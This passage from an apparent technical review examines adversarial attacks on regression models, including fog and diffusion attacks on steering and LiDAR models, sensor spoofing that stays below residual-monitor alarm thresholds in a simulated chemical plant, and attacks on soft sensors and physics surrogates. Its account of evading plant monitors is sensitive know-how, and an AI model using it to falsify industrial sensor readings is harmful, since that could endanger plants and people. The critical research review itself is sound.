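The aim is a deviation of at least θ for every image, but the formula does not enforce this minimum. Since θ is a constant, it disappears from the gradient, and training pushes the deviation up by the same amount whether it is 0.1 or 2 radians. Large deviations on some images can also offset failures on others. If one image has a deviation of 2 radians and another has zero, the average loss is −0.5, the same as if both had a deviation of 1 radian.

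Replacing the loss with max{0, θ − ‖N(φ(x)) − N(x)‖} would fix both problems. The first pair would then have an average loss of 0.25 and the second a loss of zero. The attack on brain signals used a penalty of this form.

Machiraju and Balasubramanian report that with θ = 0 the loss became strongly negative and the images deteriorated, while θ = 0.5 worked well. With the formula as written, θ can affect the results only by changing when training stops, and any other difference would be due to chance.

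### How much of the error comes from ordinary fog?

The two steering models, AutoPilot and Comma AI, have typical errors of about 12° and 13° on clear test images. The table gives the average deviations for fog made with CycleGAN.

| Model | Attacking fog compared with ordinary generated fog | Attacking fog, model trained on clear images | Attacking fog, model trained on foggy images |
|---|---|---|---|
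| AutoPilot | 62° | 104° | 10° |
| Comma AI | 44° | 108° | 11° |

The study's headline figure of nearly 1 radian comes from the first column. It is the difference between the predictions for two foggy versions of a scene, one made with the regression loss and one without. The loss is meant to increase a different quantity, the deviation from the prediction for the clear image.

The second column probably shows that deviation, though the paper does not define it clearly. If so, and if both columns use the same images, ordinary fog alone must shift AutoPilot by at least 41° on average and Comma AI by at least 64°. Much of the error would then come from testing the models in weather they had never seen rather than from the attack. Ordinary fog is the natural control, as random noise is for a bounded attack, but Machiraju and Balasubramanian do not report its effect relative to clear images.

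Training on foggy images cut the deviation by about 90%. The study did not train a new fog generator against the retrained models or report how well those models steer in clear weather. A new generator might still produce fog that misleads them, as generators have done with other adversarially trained steering models.

### Who judged the realism?

Unlike a hard norm budget, a discriminator does not guarantee any limit on the change. Its score depends on its training data, and the generator can trade a worse score for a larger steering error.

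The discriminator in PhysGAN measures how closely the new sign resembles the original, while the one in the fog study measures how plausible the new image looks by comparing it with photographs of real fog. All of those photographs come from around Zurich, so the fog discriminator may also favor images that look more like Swiss streets.

Kong and colleagues call their signs "visually indistinguishable" from the originals but report no test with people and no measured distance between the original and altered signs. They say they inserted well-known advertisements because the original signs were too blurred for anyone to verify the resemblance.

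Machiraju and Balasubramanian asked ten people to judge attacking fog generated by CycleGAN. On average, 48% found it realistic enough compared with real foggy photographs, but that figure means little without the share who accepted the real photographs. When asked to choose between attacking fog and ordinary generated fog, 43% preferred the attacking fog. This suggests that the regression loss did not greatly harm the images, but ten people are too few to rule out a moderate drop in quality.

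In a larger test, *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 34,000 ratings from 346 people on six attacks against image classifiers. The attacks had no norm bound on the pixels. Three were based on colour changes and three on diffusion models, and none produced imperceptible changes. An earlier survey of 87 people, in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (2023), found a diffusion attack less noticeable than PGD. The results are compatible, since an attack can be harder to spot than PGD and still be visible.

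Fazlija and colleagues accept an altered image only if people would still assign it the original class and its average rating for signs of editing is within a set tolerance of the original's. A steering model outputs an angle instead of a class, so the first condition would have to compare angles. Testers could show the clear and altered images to separate groups, ask each group for a steering angle, and accept the change only if the average answers differ by less than, say, 2°. Neither 2020 study ran such a test.

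### Diffusion models as generators

A diffusion model creates an image by removing noise from a random starting point in many small steps. An attacker can nudge each step towards an image that the target model misreads. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (Bouras, Makris and colleagues, 2026) does this for LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. It attacks segmentation networks, which are classifiers that assign a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel.

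The diffusion model takes 50 steps. In the first half it forms the scene undisturbed. After each later step, the attack moves the model's internal representation z by a fixed length s in the direction that most increases the segmentation loss:

z ← z + s · g / ‖g‖₂

Here g is the gradient of the loss. Running the same process without the nudges gives a clean scene for comparison. The table shows how much segmentation accuracy falls relative to the clean scenes, for the attacked network and a second network. The last column shows how far the generated scans, as a group, are from real ones. SegPGD is a version of PGD for segmentation.

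| Attack | Fall, attacked network | Fall, second network | Distance from real scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 106.9 |
| Diffusion, s = 6 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 108.6 |
| Diffusion, s = 10 | 64.2% | 58.4% | 136.1 |
| SegPGD, ε = 0.004 | 53.3% | 21.7% | 106.9 |
| SegPGD, ε = 0.016 | 91.6% | 60.0% | 107.8 |

Bouras and colleagues emphasise that diffusion with s = 6 transfers better than SegPGD with ε = 0.004 at similar realism. But SegPGD with ε = 0.016 lowers both networks' scores more than either diffusion setting, and its scans are closer to real ones by this distance measure. The measure may be insensitive to faint noise, and no people rated the scans. The networks also segmented the clean generated scenes poorly. The network under attack scored only 9.2 out of 100 for overlap with the correct regions, so the percentages are drops from a low starting point.

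*Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) creates fog without a trained generator. It builds the fog from a mathematical noise pattern and adjusts it in 20 gradient steps. The formula keeps the change fog-like, so the attack doesn't need a discriminator. It targets classifiers of aerial and satellite images.

### The nearest work on regression

No published attack seems to use a diffusion model to push a regression model's output past a limit while the true value stays the same. The closest methods, from *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (Ha and Bender, 2025), are meant to explain predictions rather than attack them. They alter photographs of faces until a model's age estimate comes close to a chosen value, such as 80 for a young face. One runs PGD through a diffusion model that filters out unnatural patterns. The other changes only a compact code for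 the face's main features.

They want the face to really look older, so the true value is supposed to change. To check this, they ran a second age model on the results. On an age scale from 0 to 1, its predictions differed from the first model's by 0.26 on average for the filtered PGD images and by 0.18 for the other method. This difference suggests that part of the shift exploits the first model and does not reflect a visible change in age, which is a flaw in an explanation but would be useful to an attacker.

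Ha and Bender also noticed that their method often added glasses to make a face seem older. When they used an image editor to put glasses on people in sample photos, the age estimates rose by seven years on average and by eleven in one case. Glasses do not change a person's age, so the increase is a regression error caused by a natural-looking change with no norm bound.

They conclude that regression needs larger changes to the image than classification. This is partly because their targets of 10 and 80 years are far from the clean predictions. If an operating limit is just above the clean prediction, a much smaller change might be enough to cross it.

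Researchers have so far used diffusion to create test conditions for steering models. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) changed the weather and scenery in a driving simulator without using the steering model's errors to guide the images. They left out changes that might require a different steering angle, such as snow that reduces the tyres' grip. An automatic check also rejected images in which the shape of the road had changed. Human raters agreed on whether the road was the same in 87 image pairs. The check had accepted 51 of these pairs, and the raters found a different road in only three of the 51.

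The new conditions exposed 600 failures in four steering models, 20 times as many as the simulator's own weather settings did. In total, 35 people took part in the ratings of road shape and realism. The editing method whose images they found least realistic also caused the most failures. Baresi and colleagues suggest that its images may have caused more failures because they looked unnatural or differed more from the training data. Some of the 600 failures may therefore never occur on a real road.

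## Simulated chemical plants: changes that must agree with other sensors

Plant readings have to agree with one another because physics and pipework link temperatures, flows and pressures, whereas PhysGAN's signs and the generated fog only had to look natural.

A closed vessel of boiling water might normally run between 150 °C, where its pressure is about 4.8 bar, and 180 °C, where its pressure is about 10 bar. In a reading of 180 °C and 4.8 bar, each value is within its normal range, but boiling water cannot be in that state.

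Small changes can also produce a physically impossible combination of readings. At 165 °C the pressure is 7.0 bar. Suppose an attacker raises the temperature reading by 2 °C and lowers the pressure reading by 0.2 bar. At 167 °C the gauge should show about 7.4 bar, but it shows 6.8 bar. If the measured pressure is normally within 0.1 bar of the pressure expected at the measured temperature, comparing the two exposes the change.

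### What a relation costs the attacker

In the earlier linear example, the sensitivities to scaled temperature, flow and pressure are 30, −20 and 10, and an L∞ budget of 0.133 raises the prediction from 92 to the limit of 100. Suppose the flow carries heat into the vessel, so that the temperature and flow readings must rise by the same scaled amount. Raising both by ε increases the prediction by 30ε − 20ε = 10ε, and raising the pressure by ε adds another 10ε. The total is 20ε instead of 60ε, so the attacker needs a budget of 0.4, three times as much.

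If the flow is coolant, the temperature should rise when the flow falls. The best unrestricted attack already moves the two readings this way, so the required budget stays at 0.133. A relation between inputs protects a model only if the most harmful perturbation violates it.

### Monitors that predict one sensor from the others

In *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018) use data on normal operation to learn how sensor readings relate to one another. For each monitored sensor s, a regression model fₛ predicts its reading from those of the other sensors. An alarm goes off if the residual, the gap between the predicted and actual readings, exceeds a threshold τₛ.

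In the studies described so far, the attacker tries to push a regression model's output past a limit. Here the regression models guard the plant, and the attacker must keep their residuals below the alarm thresholds while shifting a critical reading as far as possible. With y for the true readings and ỹ for the altered ones, the problem is:

maximise ỹ_critical subject to

- |ỹₛ − fₛ(the other altered readings)| ≤ τₛ for every monitored sensor
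- |ỹₛ − yₛ| ≤ ηₛ for every sensor
- at most B sensors changed

The first condition is new. It applies even to unaltered sensors, because changing one reading can make another look wrong. The second condition bounds each sensor separately, and the third is an L0 limit.

Ghafouri and colleagues mostly minimise the critical reading, which is the same problem with the signs reversed. A false reading can change the plant itself. For example, if the temperature reading is too low, the controller heats the reactor.

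A small example shows the effect of the monitors. Let p be the change in a critical reading and q the change in a supporting one, both in scaled units. The critical sensor's monitor predicts that p will be 0.8q, and q can be at most 1. The table gives the largest p that raises no alarm.

| Readings changed | Monitors | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical only | on the critical sensor | 0.10 | 0.05 |
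| Both | on the critical sensor | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Both | on both sensors | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In the last row, a second monitor compares q with its expected value, 0.8p. Halving the thresholds then halves the attacker's reach, but has little effect if no monitor checks the supporting sensor.

### What the NP-hardness result means

Ghafouri and colleagues prove that the attacker's problem is NP-hard. They start from the known hard problem of finding k points in a network such that no two are linked. They turn each point into a sensor, set every threshold to zero, and choose the monitors so that the critical reading can reach k + 1 only if such a set of points exists. A fast method for solving every instance of the attacker's problem would therefore solve every instance of the network problem quickly.

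This result gives a plant little protection, because it concerns the worst case and the monitors in the proof are artificial functions that count non-zero readings. With linear monitors, the hard part is choosing which sensors to change. There are about 749,000 ways to choose five sensors out of 41, but for each choice the remaining problem is a linear programme, which computers solve quickly. For neural networks, Ghafouri and colleagues use local linear approximations, which do not guarantee the best solution.

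### Neural networks were easier to evade

The tests used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant from 1993 that serves as a benchmark for control methods. It has 41 measurements, 12 control inputs and six safety limits on five critical readings: the reactor's pressure, temperature and level, and the levels in two other vessels. Ghafouri and colleagues trained linear regressions, small neural networks and averages of the two on 20 simulated runs of 72 hours each.

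The networks predicted the critical readings more accurately than the linear models did, but they tended to let the attacker shift those readings further, often much further, without an alarm. So did the averaged models. A likely reason is that a linear model's sensitivity to each input is the same whatever the readings are, while a network's varies. An attacker can therefore look for combinations of readings at which the network's prediction moves unusually far, a weakness that accuracy on normal data does not reveal.

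The size of the gap depends on the thresholds, and the paper doesn't report how they were set for this comparison. A more accurate monitor can use a tighter threshold with the same number of false alarms, which might close part of the gap.

Only the five critical sensors had monitors. The monitors used the other 36 readings and nine control inputs, but none checked those 36 readings against one another. This setup resembles the middle row of the table, so some of the vulnerability may come from missing monitors rather than the type of model.

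In one simulated run, a sensor attack drove the reactor pressure above 3,000 kPa, past its safety limit, within about two hours. The comparison of the monitors measures how far the readings could shift but doesn't count how often the plant crossed a limit.

### Tighter thresholds and more false alarms

Ghafouri and colleagues treat the choice of thresholds as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to thresholds first, knowing that the attacker will respond with the best undetected attack. The defender tries to minimise the largest shift in any critical reading without letting total false alarms rise by more than a set amount.

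The method lowers the threshold for the critical reading that the attack can shift furthest. It then raises the threshold for the one that the attack can shift least, so that the total number of false alarms stays about the same. It recomputes the attack and repeats both steps. In the simulated plant, it began by lowering the threshold for the level in the product stripper, one of the two other vessels, and raising the threshold for the reactor temperature.

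The starting point was one false alarm an hour across all monitors, or 24 a day, which operators might soon learn to ignore. The simulation records a reading every 36 seconds, so this allows a false alarm in 1% of time steps. Suppose two monitors share this allowance equally and their residuals follow a normal distribution. Each threshold is then 2.81 standard deviations. Lowering the first threshold by 7%, to 2.60, uses 93% of the allowance, so the second must rise by 21%, to 3.40. Slightly tighter monitoring of one sensor can therefore require much looser monitoring of another.

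With linear monitors, the method significantly reduced the attack's effect without increasing the total number of false alarms. Ghafouri and colleagues did not try it on the neural networks, which were more vulnerable.

When the control logic is simple, a monitor can use an explicit formula. *SRLR* (2025) uses symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the data, to recover the rules that link sensors to pumps and valves. In one test, an attack switched off a pump, and the mismatch with the formula's prediction triggered an alarm. A coordinated change that satisfied the formula would still not trigger an alarm.

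### Known physical relations and repair layers

Engineers often know how sensor readings are related without having to learn it from data. *ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an electric current that splits into two branches. If the branch meters read 6 and 4 amperes, the main meter must read 10. Raising the main reading by 1 requires raising the branch readings by a total of 1, so the changes must satisfy the same relation as the readings. Other relations are inequalities; for example, the flow in a main pipe may have to be at least the sum of the flows in two of its branches. An inequality restricts the search only when a step would violate it.

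Their two-variable example shows how a required relation between inputs slows an attack. The inputs start at x = 0.4 and y = 1.2 and must satisfy 2x + y = 2, while the attacker tries to increase the loss 2x² + 2y². Without the relation, the loss rises from this point at a rate of at most 5.1 per unit of distance. Along the line 2x + y = 2, the maximum rate is 3.6, about 70% as fast.

Li and colleagues tested classifiers that separate normal data from false data. In a simulated power grid, perturbations that satisfied the relations between sensor readings cut a classifier's detection rate to between 4% and 28%, although the attacker had no access to the classifier. An earlier method used a neural network to learn the relations from data, but over 90% of the examples it produced broke them. Altering more sensors did not reliably help the attacker, because the changes then had to satisfy more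 relations.

On data from a water treatment testbed, a classifier's detection rate fell to 1–2%. But the classifier had learned to recognise readings with random noise added, so the result is weak evidence about detectors trained on realistic faults.

A generator network can also produce examples that respect relations between features. *Deep Generative Models as an Adversarial Attack Strategy for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues, 2024) adds a constraint layer that corrects any generated example that breaks a list of linear rules, changing it as little as possible. In credit data, for instance, the average transaction cannot exceed the largest one. The layer can operate during training or only on the finished generator's output.

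They tested four types of generator on three classifiers and four datasets. Repairing only the finished output raised the success rate in 38 of the 48 combinations, and using the layer during training raised it in 37. Part of this gain is automatic, because an example counted as a success only if it satisfied the rules. Only one type of generator substantially raised the classifiers' error rates. A genetic search that used no generator had the highest success rate in nine of 12 comparisons. The layer added at most 0.12 seconds to the time needed to generate examples, but training with it took up to 4.7 times as long.

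These studies did not test ConAML or the constraint layer on regression models, though Ghafouri and colleagues used regression models as monitors. The relations involve only the inputs, so they would apply unchanged to a regression model. The success rates would not carry over, because they are based on how often the predicted class changed.

### Soft sensors

A soft sensor is a regression model that estimates a hard-to-measure quantity from others that are easy to measure. A controller may act on its output directly.

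Attackers using the usual gradient methods try to increase the squared error, so they need the true value. For a soft sensor, that value may come from a laboratory hours later, if at all. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural-Network-Based Soft Sensors: Directly Attack Output* (Kong and Ge, 2022) instead proposes an attack on the output, as its subtitle indicates.

Such an attack lets the attacker choose whether the estimate rises or falls without knowing the true value. With only one step, it is no stronger than an attack on the squared error, because the gradients of the output and the squared error differ only by a factor.

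*Adversarial Attacks for Neural Network-Based Industrial Soft Sensors* (Chen, Zhu and He, 2024) adds a "mirror output attack" and a "translation mirror output attack". Judging by their names, both seem to use a reflected copy of the normal output as the target, with a shift in the second.

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-based Soft Sensors* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent attack on soft sensors that uses diffusion models (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026). Diffusion attacks on regression models therefore exist, at least for industrial data.

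Guo and colleagues propose a defence that combines adversarial training with a detector. Detectors tend to miss small perturbations, and adversarial training often leads to robust overfitting, in which a model does much better against the perturbations it trained on than against new ones. They therefore use the detector only for larger perturbations and train the soft sensor on small ones, so that it can cope with those the detector misses.

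The defence was tested on a soft sensor that estimates how much a rotor deforms with heat. The table gives the range of mean absolute errors across four attacks.

| Soft sensor | Normal inputs | Small perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.033–0.039 | 0.038–0.045 |
| Conventional adversarial training | 0.035–0.041 | 0.027–0.039 |
| New training method | 0.033–0.039 | 0.014–0.028 |

The small perturbations raised the undefended model's error by only 8% to 36%. Both adversarially trained models were more accurate on attacked inputs than on normal ones, which is surprising because an attack should not improve a prediction.

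One possible explanation is that the attacks used the true value to decide whether to raise or lower the prediction. Each perturbation would then contain a clue about the true value, and a model trained on such perturbations could learn to use it. Testing the models on perturbations made without the true value would show whether this happened.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the choice of training examples. Under one of the attacks, conventional adversarial training gives an error of 0.031. Restricting it to small perturbations reduces the error to 0.024, and the new method reduces it to 0.020. An earlier method against robust overfitting, from *Adversarial Robustness Enhancement for Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), gives 0.022.

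The detector identified larger perturbations with 98.4% to 99.6% accuracy. The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that between a quarter and a third of the test inputs contained such perturbations. If the rest were clean, the detector wrongly flagged 0.3% to 1.4% of them. In a plant where one input in 1,000 contained a large perturbation, only about 7% of alarms would be genuine at a false-alarm rate of 1.4%.

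### How much does the attacker know?

Ghafouri and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything about the plant and its monitors. Li and colleagues object that a real attacker would rarely know the readings of sensors outside its control. In *FEVA-ICS*, Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues (2026) criticize research on intrusion detection in industrial systems more broadly. They say that many studies assume full access to the model and to the data processing before and after it, which is rarely realistic, and that studies often describe the preprocessing too poorly for others to reproduce the results.

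Preprocessing can change the result considerably. If a model averages ten readings before making a prediction, changing one of them by 0.4 changes the model's input by only 0.04. A perturbation designed for the averaged input gives little information about which changes to the individual readings would have the same effect.

Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge still makes sense when setting alarm thresholds, because a limit on what a fully informed attacker can do also applies to anyone who knows less. This assumption is less suitable for estimating how likely an attack is to succeed. But secrecy is not a dependable defence, since Li and colleagues evaded most detection without access to the classifiers.

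### Training against a restricted adversary

The bilevel method in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* includes a limit on the adversary's changes in the training itself. "Bilevel" means that one optimisation problem contains another. The learner chooses the weights w of a linear model, and the adversary responds by altering m examples to bring their predictions close to chosen targets. The learner's problem is

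min over w of [ max F(w, X) over all X in S(w) ]

Here F is the average squared error on the ordinary data plus the average squared error on the altered data X, and S(w) is the set of the adversary's best responses to the weights w. If there are several best responses, the learner assumes the adversary will choose the one that is worst for the learner.

The adversary must keep the cosine similarity between the original and altered inputs at or above a minimum. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between the two input vectors and ignores their magnitudes. Changing the inputs from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6) gives a similarity of 0.96, which passes a minimum of 0.95. Doubling the original inputs to (1.2, 1.6) gives a similarity of 1, the same as leaving them unchanged.

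This is a serious weakness in a linear model without a constant term, such as the one the paper defines. To raise a prediction from 0.5 to 0.7, the adversary can multiply every input by 1.4 and keep a perfect similarity. Scaling the inputs this way can move any positive prediction to any positive target. The learner's error on the altered examples then depends only on the targets and the true values, not on the weights. Among weights that give positive predictions, ordinary regression therefore already solves the problem as written.

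The method nevertheless had a lower error than ordinary regression on the partly altered wine and property data. Its solver only approximates the conditions for a solution, so it probably works like training with a few altered examples added. It did best with only one altered example for wine and two for property. Because F averages the two groups separately, a single altered example carries as much weight as all the ordinary ones together.

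The study also treats the inputs that the adversary changed least, such as chlorides in wine, as the most vulnerable. In the linear calculation with an L2 budget, the best attack makes the largest changes to the most influential inputs, so an input that changed little may hardly affect the prediction.

Cosine similarity would not exclude the impossible steam readings either, because it does not account for how pressure depends on temperature. To train a soft sensor this way, an engineer could replace the similarity limit with the residual thresholds that Ghafouri and colleagues use, so the simulated adversary must keep the readings consistent with one another.

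## Models that stand in for physics simulations: power flow and reactor cooling

A surrogate is a fast learned model that stands in for a physics simulation. Engineers run the simulation many times, train the surrogate on the results, and then use the surrogate where the simulation would be too slow. The heat exchanger surrogates described below produce a prediction in about two milliseconds, while the simulation they stand in for takes 45 to 90 minutes.

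With a surrogate, an engineer can run the simulator on the changed input and compare its output with the surrogate's. The earlier cases had no such test. For example, nobody could say how tired a driver with slightly different brain signals would have been. The simulator only approximates the real plant, however. And if an attacker has falsified a reading without changing the plant, the surrogate's output should be compared with the simulator's output for the original input.

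### Comparing the surrogate with the simulator

Suppose the surrogate and the simulator both give 92 for the original input, and the limit is 100. Three outcomes matter for an alarm.

| Surrogate, changed input | Simulator, changed input | Outcome | Shift from clean prediction | Error against simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 93 | The surrogate is wrong: a false alarm | 9 | 8 |
| 101 | 101 | The true state has crossed the limit and the surrogate is right | 9 | 0 |
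| 93 | 101 | The true state has crossed the limit and the surrogate is wrong: a missed alarm | 1 | 8 |

Measuring only the shift from the clean prediction, as in the brain-signal and steering attacks, doesn't separate the first two cases and doesn't detect the missed alarm. The error against the simulator doesn't distinguish a false alarm from a missed one, so a test for an operating limit has to compare both the model's output and the simulator's with that limit.

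Sun (2025), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, writes F for the surrogate and G for the simulator, and separates three measures of error:

- against the clean prediction: ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖
- against the old true answer: ‖F(x + δ) − G(x)‖
- against the simulator, run again: ‖F(x + δ) − G(x + δ)‖

Sun argues that a good surrogate's output should change as the simulator's does. An attack should therefore use input changes that make the two outputs diverge, and finding them requires the sensitivities of both the surrogate and the simulator.

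If the earlier linear model, with sensitivities of 30, −20 and 10, is a surrogate for a simulator with sensitivities of 30, −5 and 10, it is wrong only about the second input. With an L2 budget of 0.1, the attack that changes the surrogate's output most puts most of the change into the first input, where the surrogate and simulator agree, and causes an error of 0.8. Changing only the second input changes the surrogate's output less but causes an error of 1.5.

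In one published example, Sun's attack on a surrogate for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, raised the loss between the surrogate and the simulator from 34.82 to 263.9.

### A power flow surrogate that misses low voltages

Grid operators solve the AC power flow equations to calculate the voltages and power flows that result from a given pattern of generation and demand. Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, attacked CANOS-PF, a surrogate for these equations. CANOS-PF is a graph neural network with about 7.5 million weights, and it passes information between neighbouring points of the grid. Parker trained it on 48,600 solved cases of a standard test grid with 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads meet.

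The attack targets the voltage at the nine load buses and the reactive power at the other five. Reactive power flows back and forth without doing useful work, but it supports the voltage. All values are per-unit (multiples of a reference value), so a normal voltage is close to 1.

Parker posed two problems. The first looks for the largest gap between the surrogate and the equations in one chosen output i:

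maximise F(x)ᵢ − G(x)ᵢ subject to L ≤ x ≤ U

L and U are the lower and upper bounds of each input in the standard test case. They are the only constraint on the change, so the search covers the whole operating range rather than a small region around one input. Parker solved the problem in both directions for each bus and found errors of up to 3.7 per-unit in reactive power and 0.08 per-unit in voltage. The lower voltage limit is 0.94, so an error of 0.08 is larger than the gap between a voltage of 1 and the limit. The surrogate also overestimated voltages by more than it underestimated them, and overestimates are the errors that hide low voltages.

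The second problem starts from a training example x₀ and looks for the smallest change that produces a missed alarm:

minimise ‖x − x₀‖₁ subject to F(x)ᵢ ≥ 0.94 and G(x)ᵢ ≤ 0.90

The norm ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes, and minimising it tends to leave most inputs unchanged. The surrogate's predicted voltage must be within the limit while the true voltage is at least 0.04 below that limit. Of the attacks covered so far, this one comes closest to testing an operating limit directly.

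Parker tried ten training examples with each of the nine load buses and found a solution in 64 of the 90 cases. Most solutions changed only one or two inputs, and one changed a single voltage by just 0.04. Many moved generator voltages close to their own lower limit of 0.94, so Parker suggested adding more low-voltage cases to the training data. The model's failures may therefore reflect a gap in that data more than the kind of hidden pattern that PGD finds in images.

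Parker kept the demand at every bus and the voltage at one reference bus fixed, and expects worse errors if the attacker can also change the demand. One published solution doesn't quite match this description, because it changes the voltage at all five buses that are not load buses, and one of those must be the reference bus.

The optimiser relies on gradients and assumes a smooth function, but this network is not smooth. It still reached a valid solution in 74% of attempts. Only an exact search could show whether better solutions exist, or whether the failed cases have any valid solution. Parker calls the study a proof of concept on one small grid. Whether the method works on larger grids depends on how quickly a computer can differentiate the network.

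The results also suggest a check that needs little compute and no simulator. Parker reports how badly each prediction violates the balance of power at the buses, which can be calculated from the prediction and the inputs alone. This violation averaged 0.3 on the 87 adversarial inputs but never exceeded 0.017 on the training data. A threshold between the two would probably catch most of these attacks, although the training figures vary so little that they may be averages over batches. An attacker who knew about the check could add it to the problem as another constraint.

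### Four surrogates for a heat exchanger

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) attacked surrogates for a simulated heat exchanger representative of designs that researchers are studying for advanced reactors. The surrogates take the velocity and temperature of the incoming fluid and the heat flux at 100 points along the wall, for a total of 102 inputs. They predict the pressure and three components of velocity at each of 3,977 points, or 15,908 numbers.

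All four surrogates are neural operators, networks that learn to turn one function, such as heat flux along a wall, into another, such as a flow field. On unchanged test inputs their errors are almost the same, between 1.3% and 1.5%. They differ in how they process the inputs and build the output:

- S-DeepONet reads the heat flux values one after another with a recurrent network.
- POD-DeepONet predicts how to combine 32 fixed patterns for each output variable.
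- MIMONet encodes the inputs and the location separately and joins the results end to end.
- NOMAD multiplies the encoded inputs by the encoded location.

Roy and colleagues let the attacker change one, three, five or ten inputs (an L0 budget). Each new value had to lie within one standard deviation of that input's average in the training data. An attack succeeded if the predicted field differed from the clean prediction by more than 30% in L2 norm over all the outputs.

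The search used differential evolution, which needs only the surrogate's outputs, not its gradients. The method keeps a population of candidates, each of which lists the inputs to change and their new values. In every round, it creates new candidates by taking the best one so far and adding a scaled difference between two others. A new candidate replaces an old one if it moves the output further. The differences shrink as the candidates converge, so the search ranges widely at first and then takes smaller steps. The method suits an L0 budget because the choice of which inputs to change has no gradient.

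| Surrogate | 1 input | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 9.4% | 13.1% | 22.6% | 36.1% |
| NOMAD | 8.6% | 22.6% | 47.7% | 62.3% |
| S-DeepONet | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 100% |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5% | 25.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% |

The attack succeeded against S-DeepONet in 94.5% of cases with three changed inputs (95% confidence interval 91.4% to 96.5%). It succeeded against MIMONet in only 22.6% of cases even with five (18.3% to 27.6%), a difference too large to be due to chance.

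Both intervals are consistent with the 310 test inputs that Roy and colleagues say they used throughout, but some others are too wide for that many inputs. For S-DeepONet with five changes, the interval is 95.2% to 100%, which corresponds to about 76 inputs.

Differential evolution also misses some perturbations. PGD succeeded more often on NOMAD with ten changes (82% compared with 66%) but reached only 6% on S-DeepONet with three changes. The success rates in the table are therefore lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve within the same budget.

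The comparison with random changes is less convincing. Random changes to three inputs succeeded against S-DeepONet in 1% of cases, but each test input got 50 random trials, whereas differential evolution could try up to 18,000 candidates. If every test input were equally easy to attack, 18,000 random trials would succeed in about 97% of cases. Test inputs surely differ, so the real figure would be lower. Measuring how much differential evolution adds would require a random search with the same number of trials.

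### Why S-DeepONet moves so easily

Roy and colleagues explain the gap with two quantities. The first is the size of the sensitivities: sᵢ is the L2 length of the change in the whole output field per unit change in input i. The second is the effective perturbation dimension, which measures how many inputs share the sensitivity:

d_eff = (s₁ + … + sₙ)² / (s₁² + … + sₙ²)

d_eff is 1 if one input has all the sensitivity and 100 if 100 inputs share it equally. For sensitivities of 30, 20 and 10, d_eff is 60² / 1,400, or about 2.6.

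| Surrogate | d_eff | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.0 | 0.0003 |
| S-DeepONet | 4.4 | 0.0008 |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 0.0022 |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 0.0023 |

MIMONet has a higher average sensitivity than S-DeepONet, but that sensitivity is spread over about 32 inputs, so changing five of them uses only a small part of it. S-DeepONet's sensitivity is concentrated in four or five inputs. If each surrogate's total sensitivity were divided equally among its effective inputs, changing three inputs to S-DeepONet would move the output 1.5 to 2 times as far as changing five inputs to MIMONet.

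The recurrent network in S-DeepONet is the likely cause. It condenses the entire heat flux profile into one final list of numbers that every output depends on, so a few input changes that alter this list shift the whole field. POD-DeepONet is sensitive to even fewer inputs, which is consistent with it having the highest success rate when only one input is changed. Further changes add little because they fall on inputs that hardly affect the output, and the 32 fixed patterns also limit how distorted the output can become.

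The two quantities don't fully explain how often the attack succeeds. NOMAD and MIMONet have nearly the same values for both, yet ten changes succeed in 62.3% of cases against one model and 36.1% against the other. Sensitivities describe how a model responds to small changes, and this attack makes larger ones.

### Few changes, but large ones

The new values must stay within 4.25 to 4.77 m/s for velocity, 275 to 309 K for temperature and 6.3 to 18.9 kW/m² for heat flux. All three ranges lie within the heat exchanger's design range. But the bound limits the new values, not the size of the change. An inlet temperature of 263 K, the lowest in the data, could jump by 46 K, and a heat flux close to zero could rise by three standard deviations, compared with the 0.15 standard deviations allowed in the wind study.

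A value within its own range can also be implausible next to its neighbours. In every training simulation, the heat flux follows half of a sine wave, and only the height of the wave varies, so one number determines all 100 heat flux values. Changing a few of them puts spikes into a smooth curve, and the surrogates' training data contained no spikes.

Roy and colleagues say that the changed inputs stay within the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of training inputs. This cannot be true of altered heat flux profiles, because the training profiles are half sine waves and any weighted average of them is another half sine wave. A monitor that predicts each value from the others, like those for the chemical plant, would easily detect a spike in the profile. Changes to the inlet velocity or temperature alone do not have this problem.

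The claim that the attacks are hard to detect is also only partly true. Attacks with one change succeeded in 17.1% of cases, and all the successful ones passed a standard check for unusual outputs. Attacks on S-DeepONet with three changes succeeded in 94.5% of cases, but none of the successful ones passed the check.

### Did the true field change as well?

Roy and colleagues measure every error against the surrogate's clean prediction. They used the simulator to produce the training and test data but report no runs on changed inputs, so the true field for those inputs is unknown. The success rates therefore measure how far the surrogates' predictions moved and can't be read as error against the true field.

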